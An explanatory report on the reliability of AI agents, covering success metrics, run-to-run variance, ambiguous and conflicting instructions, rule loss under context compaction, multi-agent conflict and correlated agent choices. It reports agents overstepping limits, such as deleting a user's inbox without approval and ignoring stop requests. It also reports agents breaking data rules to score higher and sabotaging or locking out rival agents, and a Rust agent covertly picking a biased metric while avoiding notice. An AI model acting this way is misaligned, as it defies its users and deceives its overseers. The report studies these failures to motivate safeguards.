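Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. Pass^*k* suits the purchasing agent, because the wholesaler delivers every order the agent places, including the wrong ones.

Testers do not know *p*, so they estimate both measures from a larger number of runs. If the agent solves task *i* in *c*ᵢ out of *m* runs, and there are *N* tasks, then

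pass@*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

pass^*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)]

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 runs. The ten runs form 45 possible pairs. Both runs succeed in 15 of those pairs, so pass^2 is 33 per cent. Both fail in 6, so pass@2 is 87 per cent.

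Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness at its recommended temperature. The average success rate for a single run was 34.4 per cent, while pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) was 52.9 per cent and pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5 per cent. If every task had the same 34.4 per cent chance of success, pass@5 would be about 88 per cent and pass^5 about 0.5 per cent, so the chance of success must differ widely between tasks.

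A simple mixture of tasks comes close to the measured figures. Suppose the agent always solves 14 per cent of the tasks, never solves 46 per cent, and solves the remaining 40 per cent half the time. The single-run average is then 34 per cent, pass@5 is 52.8 per cent and pass^5 is 15.3 per cent. Other mixtures would fit too, and the real success rates on individual tasks are probably more spread out.

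The mixture also shows that the total number of successes can stay steady even when many individual results vary. Of 500 tasks, 200 would each have a 50% chance of success. If their outcomes were independent, the number solved would have a standard deviation of only about seven tasks, or 1.4 percentage points, because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel. The measured figure was 1.5 points. An owner who cares about the total would hardly notice this variation, but a customer with one of those 200 tasks would be as likely to see it fail as succeed.

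### Later studies and signs of stability

Several studies from 2026 found agents to be fairly stable. Khurana ran 100 database questions three times with each of three models at temperature 0. The result, right or wrong, was the same all three times for 79 questions with GPT-4o, 78 with DeepSeek-3.2 and 93 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviation of the overall score was between 1.2 and 3.2 points.

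These results fit the KTH measurements better than they first appear to. A coin-flip task gives the same result in all three runs a quarter of the time, so in the mixture above, 70 per cent of tasks would look stable over three runs although only 60 per cent are. The figures of 78 and 79 per cent are not far above that, while 93 per cent suggests a steadier agent. Khurana's tasks were also much shorter, with about four to six model calls each.

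Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran all of *MM-ToolSandBox*, an Apple test with 258 tasks that involve images, three times with each of two newer models. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Another language model judged whether each run had succeeded. When that judge scored the same finished runs three times, the success rate still varied, with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. Much of the small variation between runs may therefore come from the judge. These standard deviations are all rough estimates because each comes from only three repeats.

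Longer and more open-ended tasks leave more room for variation. In Shi and colleagues' May 2026 business-software test, most tasks took more than 100 steps. Agents could earn partial credit, and taking the best of three attempts at each task raised the average score of four models by roughly 8 points. But the strongest models fully completed fewer than 4 per cent of the tasks, so bad luck on a single run does not explain most failures.

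In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task many more times. The agent had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the program the agent received scored 0.715. Three harnesses were each paired with two recent open models, and each pairing attempted the task 52 times.

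The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107. The best and worst combinations of model and harness averaged only 0.0095 apart, so luck in a single run mattered about as much as the choice of combination. Finished programs scored around 0.74, and the standard deviation was roughly two fifths of the usual improvement. Running the same finished program again changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote. Some of it may have come from changes on the model hosts' servers, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not control or record.

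Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, for instance by training the program on examples meant only for checking it, and these ten included the seven highest scores. With those runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts typically raised the score by 0.0081 over a single attempt. The differences between runs halved when the researchers tested the programs on flights from a later year, which suggests that some runs had only adapted better to the year they were tuned on.

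Training can make an agent more consistent. Abichandani and colleagues compare two runs from the same starting point, one step at a time. A pair of actions scores 0 if the actions mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise, and later steps count for less:

*U* = E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *d*(*a*ₜ, *a*′ₜ)]

Here *d* is the score for the two actions at step *t*, *γ* is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps, and E is the average over many pairs of runs. A separate network learns to predict *U* from the context, and the researchers reward the agent during training for keeping it low. The measure compares only steps with the same number, so one harmless extra call can make two otherwise identical runs look different from there on.

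The training reduced the relative variation in the agents' progress in seven of eight combinations of model and test, by up to 50.5 per cent. The reward does not depend on whether an action is correct, so an agent could earn the same reward by failing in the same way every time. That does not appear to have happened, because the agents' final progress improved in all eight combinations.

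## How agents interpret, combine and renegotiate instructions

Even a perfectly repeatable model would not carry out instructions the way an ordinary program does. Every valid statement in a programming language has one meaning, and a program that lacks a value it needs usually stops with an error. Instructions in English can be ambiguous or incomplete. A language model receives the owner's instruction together with the operator's rules, the stock record, web pages and notes from earlier runs, and it generates a likely continuation of all that text. If the instruction leaves something open, the model usually settles it without warning.

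Take the purchasing agent and "keep the shop stocked" again. The shop has 12 cartons of milk left and sells about 30 a day. It can get one delivery now and the next in four days. At least three readings are reasonable:

| What "stocked" could mean | Calculation | Milk order |
|---|---|---|
| The shelf is back at its usual 60 cartons | 60 − 12 | 48 |
| Milk lasts until the next delivery, with a day's sales in reserve | 5 × 30 − 12 | 138 |
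| No product is missing from the shelves | milk is not missing | 0 |

Which reading the agent picks depends on everything else in the context. A saved note that customers found no milk last Sunday makes an order for 138 more likely. A small change in wording may do the same, and testers can measure this effect by running one task with several phrasings.

### Gaps in the instruction

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that the same words can be complete in one context and underspecified in another. If the shop's records contain the line "normal milk level: 60", the first reading becomes the obvious one.

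How much a gap in the instructions matters depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. One version gave full instructions. In the other six, the goal, the inputs (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For a line-counting task, the version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary of the file, and the version with no goal named the file without saying what result was wanted. Five models each attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

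| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Inputs missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals and inputs mostly stopped agents from finishing. Unclear constraints barely affected whether agents finished, but led them to break rules along the way. The zero in the last row is partly because Huang and colleagues judged every run by the full set of rules, including those they had removed from the instructions, and supplied tools that broke them. A careful new employee would also break rules that nobody had mentioned. Agents that had received the rules kept them in 98.7 per cent of runs, so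 the problem is that agents fail to guess rules they haven't been given.

Results also varied between runs of the same instruction. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded in at least one of three runs 39.9 per cent of the time and in all three 11.0 per cent of the time, so in about 29 per cent of cases it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest with incomplete ones, so a company that tests only with complete instructions may choose the wrong agent.

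On the incomplete versions, agents in three of the harnesses asked for clarification in only 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs, and agents in the fourth asked in 26.6 per cent. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instructions. On this estimate, answers would raise success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing. A likely reason is that a task is obviously incomplete without a goal, whereas nothing in the text shows that a constraint is missing.

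Telling a model to ask more often does not solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model instead, and rewarded each question by how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

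A second reward depended on whether the query was ambiguous, which taught the model when to ask. The trained model beat the strongest competing method, which used a larger model, on three question-answering tests. It is less clear whether the same training would help an agent notice an unstated spending limit halfway through a purchase. *LHAW* (2026) reports that some agents cut corners or removed restrictions when researchers took information out of longer tasks.

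### Conflicting instructions

Another instruction can override even a complete one. The purchasing agent may receive a spending limit from the software company that operates it, a request for 138 cartons from the owner, an instruction in the wholesaler's catalogue for shops to order at least 200, and a note it wrote itself last week. Developers usually handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator above the user and the user above any text that a tool returns. But the model receives all the instructions as one sequence of tokens, with markers for who sent each part. It has learned a tendency to follow the ranking, but no code enforces it.

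Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how each one reached the model. In one scenario, five sources each specified a different style for naming data fields, and the small model Qwen3-8B followed the instruction in a tool result. Across 14 open models and nearly 1.9 million replies, position alone had a large effect. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, 72 to 95 per cent followed the first when both were in the same message, depending on the model, but only 23 to 63 per cent did when they were in separate messages.

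In many of these models, the operator's rank did little to keep its instructions from being overridden. When a policy that the operator sent first conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained to follow a hierarchy, followed the policy in most cases. In tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed the policy less often when it came as a real operator message than when the same text came in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. At most 2.9 per cent of replies mentioned the conflict, so an operator who reads only the results would rarely learn of it.

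These conflicts were mostly about harmless matters such as file names, and the study included no closed commercial models. However, even leading models were only about 40 per cent accurate in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 ranked levels of instruction.

### Instructions lost in long runs

An agent can also lose an instruction it followed earlier when the harness replaces a long context with a summary, a step developers call compaction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a user of the agent software OpenClaw, described on X how her agent had deleted her inbox. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. In her post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, she explained that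 her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost. That would explain why the agent began deleting emails, but not why it continued after she told it several times to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary left out the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8 per cent). Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had changed the task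 from suggesting deletions to making them.

In a wider test, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such side instructions on average, and they lost more when the text was longer. On one set of conversations, summaries kept about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell steadily as the text grew towards 100,000.

Newer and larger models also drop rules, though apparently less often. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks however often the harness summarised. An agent can reread its program files after a summary, but the rules exist only in its context. A test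 that scores the finished program would therefore not detect the missing rules. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as instructions about what to build.

Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90 per cent of the side instructions by extracting them, storing them separately and attaching them to each summary.

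### Changes of meaning between agents

Delegation causes a similar loss, because the receiving agent usually gets a message without the context behind it. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented travel request. A contractor asks an office chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel near a conference, and the chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent. Neither the request nor the summary includes a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

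Over many exchanges, agents can also change what they take a task to mean, as each adapts to the other's interpretation. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination. For example, agents withheld information, drifted off the task or did not ask for clarification.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, which replace free text with a form. If the field for the departure airport is empty, the booking agent stops and asks. GitHub's engineers similarly attribute such failures to "missing structure, not model capability". But a form catches only the gaps its designer foresaw. It might give the number of cartons as 138 without including the reason for that number. A buying agent that finds only 100 at the wholesaler then can't tell whether the other 38 matter.

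### Three agents with incompatible goals

Agents can renegotiate their tasks as well as prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one Python program on a shared server. One copy was instructed to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At the start, none of them had information about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each episode for four hours.

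With every model, the agents soon began to treat one another as deliberate saboteurs, although each was only following its own instructions. They stopped each other's programs, disguised their own and took away each other's access to the server. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to stop.
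- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Most episodes with the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. These categories describe only the ending, and in some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, since they can also take forceful action more quickly.

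The fighting was emergent behaviour. Nobody's instructions mentioned an opponent, and testing each agent separately would have shown three competent programmers.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the matter by comparing how well the program performed in each language and agreeing that the winner would take it over. In the case that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent proposed an objective measure while noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win. It also looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions.

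This was a good ending for the shared program, with one winner and no more sabotage. But two of the three users had lost what they asked for under a rule they had never approved. A team may want Go because its engineers know it, which a performance test doesn't measure. The choice of measure can also decide the winner. Rust tends to do well on running speed, while Go would have a better chance on compile speed.

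At most one user could get their chosen language, so the losing agents can't be blamed for failing to satisfy all three instructions. But they had no authority to decide which user's choice should win. They could have stopped and reported the conflict, and in many of the episodes that ended peacefully, agents did ask for a human to intervene. Contests and requests for human help both count as truces, so the 98 per cent figure does not show how often users would have had a say.

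Anthropic tested only its own models, in a setting designed to produce a conflict, although something it had seen in real use inspired the test. The experiment is good evidence that agents can trade away their users' instructions, but only weak evidence of how often they do. A simple server rule would have prevented the dispute by stopping agents from replacing the program until a person had approved the new language.

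### Fixed workflows and checked actions

Rules of this kind are the main remedy for unpredictable interpretation. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the order of the steps. At some steps the model proposes a result, and code checks it before carrying it out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, recommends enforcing important constraints in the surrounding software where possible, rather than relying on the model to obey its prompt. Summarisation cannot delete a rule that is part of the code. If Yue's email software had required her to click before every deletion, her emails would have survived even though her instruction was lost.

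Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, a paper from October, describe this arrangement formally. A stage of work starts from an accepted state, such as the current stock record. Within the stage, the model can take a different path on every run, and it ends with a result *y*. A function π picks out the properties of *y* that matter to the business and ignores the rest. People fix a set of conditions *C* before the run, and the agent cannot change them. Then

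accept *y* if and only if π(*y*) satisfies *C*

Only an accepted result becomes the starting point for the next stage. Two results with the same π(*y*) count as equivalent, even if the agent reached them in different ways.

For the purchasing agent, π(*y*) could consist of the product, quantity, price and wholesaler. Suppose *C* requires an approved wholesaler, a total below £200 and no more than 240 cartons in the fridge. With milk at £1 a carton, the check stops an order for 480 cartons. It accepts orders for 48, 138 and 0, so it allows all three readings of "keep the shop stocked". To choose between them, the owner has to add a condition, for example that the stock after delivery must cover four days of normal sales. Only the order for 138 meets that condition, which requires at least 108 new cartons.

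Mandl and colleagues imagine three runs in which an agent has to make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. Two runs produce different code that passes every check, and the process accepts both versions. It rejects the third because the code uses a software library that is not on the approved list. No test covers account numbers written in lower-case letters, so the two accepted versions might still treat those numbers differently.

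The check has to come before any irreversible effect, which for the shop means before the order reaches the wholesaler. Where a result is both hard to check and hard to reverse, Mandl and colleagues advise requiring human approval or not using a model. Their proposal is conceptual, they have not tested it, and they offer no general method for deciding which properties belong in π.

Dhage (2026) tested such constraints in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, with mixed results. Dhage ran two fairly small models 100 times on each of two invented tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten clauses of a contract. The constrained harness fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool at each step, checked the outputs and retried after failures. A stricter version also made the model submit its plan in a fixed format before using any tool. The table shows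 the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common record exactly.

| Task and model | No constraints | Fixed steps and checked outputs | Checked plan as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Clauses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Clauses, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixed steps and checked outputs made runs significantly more repeatable in one case and less repeatable in two. Dhage traced the differences to the wording of the plans, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. When runs succeeded, the tools, steps and outputs hardly varied with or without constraints. The rise to 98 or 100 per cent overstates the change in the agents' actions, because the harness records a standard version of any plan that passes the check in place of the model's own text, which removes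 differences of wording.

With the plan check, Gemma took 41 to 47 per cent longer than without constraints, while Qwen became faster. Both tasks followed a path that Dhage knew in advance, so the results may not apply to work where the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

Companies already place rule-based steps around their coding agents, as Mandl and colleagues found when they compared the documentation of several products in October 2026. OpenAI's Codex requires approval for tool calls marked as destructive, and Anthropic's Claude Code never approves certain critical deletions automatically. Google's Gemini CLI requires confirmation before each tool call in a folder the user has not marked as trusted. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch of the code and cannot approve or merge its own changes. These products still let the agent choose its steps and mainly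 restrict what it can affect. Claude Code can also leave some approvals to another model, whose decisions may vary from run to run. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to first consider whether a fixed workflow could do the job without an agent.

A fixed workflow is less flexible than an agent with an open brief. During a milk shortage, the agent can find a new wholesaler or buy long-life milk, but a workflow with a list of approved wholesalers and products has to stop and wait for the owner. The owner can write more rules for shortages, holidays and price rises, but each takes time and can be wrong. The four-day rule, for instance, would order far too much milk just before the shop closes for its week in August. Some work is also hard to check with code. Judging a reply to an angry customer takes about as much understanding as writing it, so a person has to read each one before it goes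 out.

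## When many agents make the same choice at once

Random differences between a million purchasing agents mostly cancel out in their total orders, but a tendency that all the agents share does not. If a price cut makes every agent slightly more likely to buy, the wholesaler receives all the extra orders on the same day.

### How shared tendencies add up

The correlation *r* measures how far two agents' choices move together. It is 1 if they always make the same choice and 0 if one agent's choice gives no information about the other's. Suppose *N* agents each have a variance of *s*² (the square of the standard deviation), and every pair has correlation *r*. The variance of their total consists of *N* terms of *s*², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *rs*², two for each pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

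*s*²[(1 − *r*)/*N* + *r*]

As *N* grows, (1 − *r*)/*N* shrinks towards zero, but the other term stays at *r* however many agents there are.

If one million agents each buy one carton of milk with probability one half, *s*² is 0.25. They buy 500,000 cartons on average, however correlated their choices are.

| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of total orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.000001 | about 700 |
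| 0.0001 | about 5,000 |
| 0.01 | about 50,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 |

A small shared influence can produce a correlation of 0.01 between agents' choices. Suppose the weather forecast raises each agent's probability of buying to 55 per cent on half of all days and lowers it to 45 per cent on the rest, and the agents otherwise choose independently. Each agent still buys half the time, and any two agents make the same choice on 50.5 per cent of days instead of 50. Yet with a million agents, total orders are close to 550,000 on some days and 450,000 on others. A wholesaler with 501,500 cartons would run out about one day in 740 if the agents were fully independent, but with the shared forecast it runs out on about half of all days. Someone who studied a single shop, or compared a few pairs of shops, would probably never notice the cause.

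The formula also implies that the average choice of *N* correlated agents varies as much as that of *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.01, the average for a million agents varies about as much as the average for 100 independent ones.

### Why agents choose alike

Copies of one model compute essentially the same probabilities from the same context. If many shops use the same purchasing product, their agents also share the operator's prompt, so their contexts differ only in each shop's own records and instructions. The agents may all read the same price list, and a mistake in the list then affects every order. An event such as a scheduled 6 a.m. start or the end of an outage can also make them act at the same moment.

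Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that something in a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company's central code repository, could trigger the same harmful behaviour in every agent that reads it. Agents can also become more alike by observing each other, but they can make the same choices without any contact.

Anthropic reported several cases of this in August 2026. In an early version of an experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer,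 which draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about.

Agents that each choose at random, independently of the others, can still make the same choice. If their model gives one name a probability of 60 per cent, about 18 of 30 agents will pick it.

These anecdotes come from laboratory settings, where agents built on Anthropic's models received the same or very similar prompts, so they do not show how often agents make the same choice in ordinary use. Anthropic expects more variety there, because agents will have different backgrounds and contexts and will presumably not all be Claude models. It still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

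### Using models from different vendors

Running some of the agents on another company's model reduces the standard deviation only if agents on different models are less correlated than agents on the same one. Suppose the correlation is 0.01 between agents on the same model and zero between agents on different models. Spreading the million agents evenly over *K* models then reduces the standard deviation from 50,000 to about 50,000/√*K*. With two models it is about 35,000, and getting it below 1,000 would take more than 3,000 unrelated models.

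Researchers have measured the correlation between models mainly by comparing their mistakes on test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. With accuracy and other features held constant, models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on these questions and about 7 points more often on another set. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

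Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models asked to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each judged 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs correctly. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. When the researchers added three of Google's Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed the correlation on this test.

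Shared errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine disagreed with the majority of human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

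Errors are less correlated in some mixtures of models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were also wrong more often. The mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for a group of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second test, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 per cent.

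A company could look for less similar models by comparing their outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured similarity with a file-compression program. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have many patterns in common. They removed the part of this similarity that came only from how often each character appeared. Among 38 models, the most different pairs shared errors about half as often as the most similar pairs, after a correction for chance, on tests unrelated to the compressed answers. This is an association in plain question answering, and nobody has shown that it holds for agents with tools and long contexts.

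Faulty test questions may inflate all these figures. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question on which four models from two companies all chose option D while the official answer was B, and the official answer may be wrong. Shared errors on a test also may not predict whether agents will place the same orders for milk. Still, the studies show that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models are independent. Anderson advises companies to monitor agents with a model from another family, which is sensible if they first check how often the two models make the same mistakes.

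Even imperfect variety among models can help a great deal, as Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring illustrates. Twenty firms with the same vacancy each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm uses the same model to rank them, the same 75 per cent never get an interview. When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent got none. Independent random rankings would leave out only 0.3 per cent, but some of the 20 per cent were probably unsuitable for the job.

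Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that variety among agents can do harm when resources are scarce. In the experiment, seven agents running on very small language models repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that only some of them could use at once, such as a charging point. When there was room for fewer than about half of them, a mixture of models that learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than a group of identical agents. With more room, the mixture did better. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software in all the cars.

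However, Johnson calculated the results for the identical agents in this comparison as if each one flipped its own coin, weighted so that average demand matched capacity. These agents did not use a language model to decide. The comparison therefore supports independent coin flips, and identical software would work in the city only if it made each car draw its own random numbers.

### Failure, retry and overload

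Simultaneous requests can overload a service that has plenty of capacity for the day's total. If 10,000 purchasing agents each send an order to a wholesaler in the same second at 6 a.m., and the wholesaler's server can accept only 1,000 orders a second, it refuses the other 9,000.

1. The server accepts 1,000 orders in the first second, and 9,000 fail.
2. The 9,000 agents all follow the same rule and wait exactly one minute. The server stands idle for most of that minute.
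3. At 6.01 the 9,000 orders arrive together, and 8,000 fail again.

This continues until 6.09, although the server could have handled all the orders in ten seconds. Real servers can do worse, because refusing a request also takes work, and a slow reply may make an agent stop waiting and send the order again.

Retries multiply when programs call each other in a chain. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes five layers of programs that each try three times. If the database at the end starts to fail, its load can rise to 3⁵, or 243, times the normal level. Agents can add more layers. If the ordering tool, the harness and the model each try three times, one failed order becomes 27 requests. AWS generally recommends retrying at only one point in the chain.

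Longer waits are not enough if all the agents wait the same length of time. Suppose the 10,000 agents wait one minute after the first failure and double the wait after each further failure. The agents that failed still retry together each time, and the last thousand orders go through at 2:31 p.m. A random wait, which engineers call jitter, spreads out the retries. If the 9,000 agents that failed at 6 a.m. each picked a random moment in the next 20 seconds, the server would receive about 450 orders a second and could accept them all. Staggering the first attempts in the same way would have prevented the failures, and AWS advises engineers to consider adding jitter to all scheduled work.

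Quotas limit the damage when agents keep retrying failed requests. In a common version, each retry uses up a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate, so a program that has run out can retry only as fast as new ones arrive. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* also recommends a maximum number of retries or a time limit, because a backlog of repeated requests can keep a service overloaded after the original fault has ended.

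Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, with no such limits and no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. At 30 requests a second, a program sends 108,000 an hour. A server-enforced quota of one request a minute would cut this to 60, regardless of the agents' prompts or how readily the model collaborates. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing, but adds that its success would depend on both.

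Jitter and quotas have limits too. Brooker (2022) points out on his engineering blog that waiting postpones work without reducing it when an overload lasts a long time and a very large number of independent customers keep sending requests. The service then needs more capacity or has to turn some customers away. Retrying a purchase can also buy the milk twice, because an agent that receives no reply cannot tell whether the first order went through. The wholesaler can prevent this by requiring a unique number on each order and ignoring any order whose number it has already processed.

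### How determinism can increase collective risk

Making every agent deterministic removes variation that was useful to the group. Suppose one million agents each buy with a probability of 55 per cent on half of days and 45 per cent on the other half. If their owners switch to greedy decoding, each agent always takes the more likely option, so all of them buy on the first kind of day and none buy on the second. Each agent becomes easier to predict, but the standard deviation of total orders rises from 50,000 to 500,000.

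That is the extreme case, because it assumes identical contexts. Shops with different stock records would place their orders on different days. The risk is greatest where agents have little information of their own and react mainly to a shared signal.

Identical deterministic agents cannot divide up work unless something differs between them. Two copies given the same input take the same action, and they keep acting identically as long as they observe the same results. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) states that such agents provably miss the best outcome in some games, and *LoopBench* (2025) makes a similar point about simple deterministic rules for agents arranged in a ring.

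In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents had ten steps to collect eight balls without communicating, and could take a ball only if exactly one of them chose it. At temperature 0, they picked the same ball, changed their choice in the same way and collided again. They never completed an episode. Calling one Leader and the other Follower did not change this, because the labels did not specify who should take which ball.

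Raising the temperature separated the agents on some steps, but random choice can't guarantee that they differ. If *N* agents choose independently from the same probabilities over *K* options, the chance that all their choices are different is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

Two agents that each choose one of eight balls at random will choose different balls 87.5 per cent of the time. If thirty agents each picked one of 1,000 equally likely branch names, all thirty names would be different only about 64 per cent of the time. Randomness also made results worse in a second version of the task, where both agents had to choose the same ball.

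Dividing the work by a difference between the agents worked better. The researchers told each agent to work out from the scene how the team should split the task, then take the part that belonged to its role. On the researchers' own set of tasks, this succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 71.1 per cent when the agents tried to predict each other's moves. For the 30 programmers, adding each agent's number to its branch name would have been enough.

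Some recent models are better at avoiding duplicate choices. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model make one choice each without communicating, and told each copy that the other ran the same model. Many models did well when matching choices were rewarded. When different choices were rewarded, copies of several open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters often made the same choice and scored close to the worst possible result. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better. But the researchers did not test these two models in larger teams, where most of the open models scored worse than a standard benchmark for uncoordinated players.

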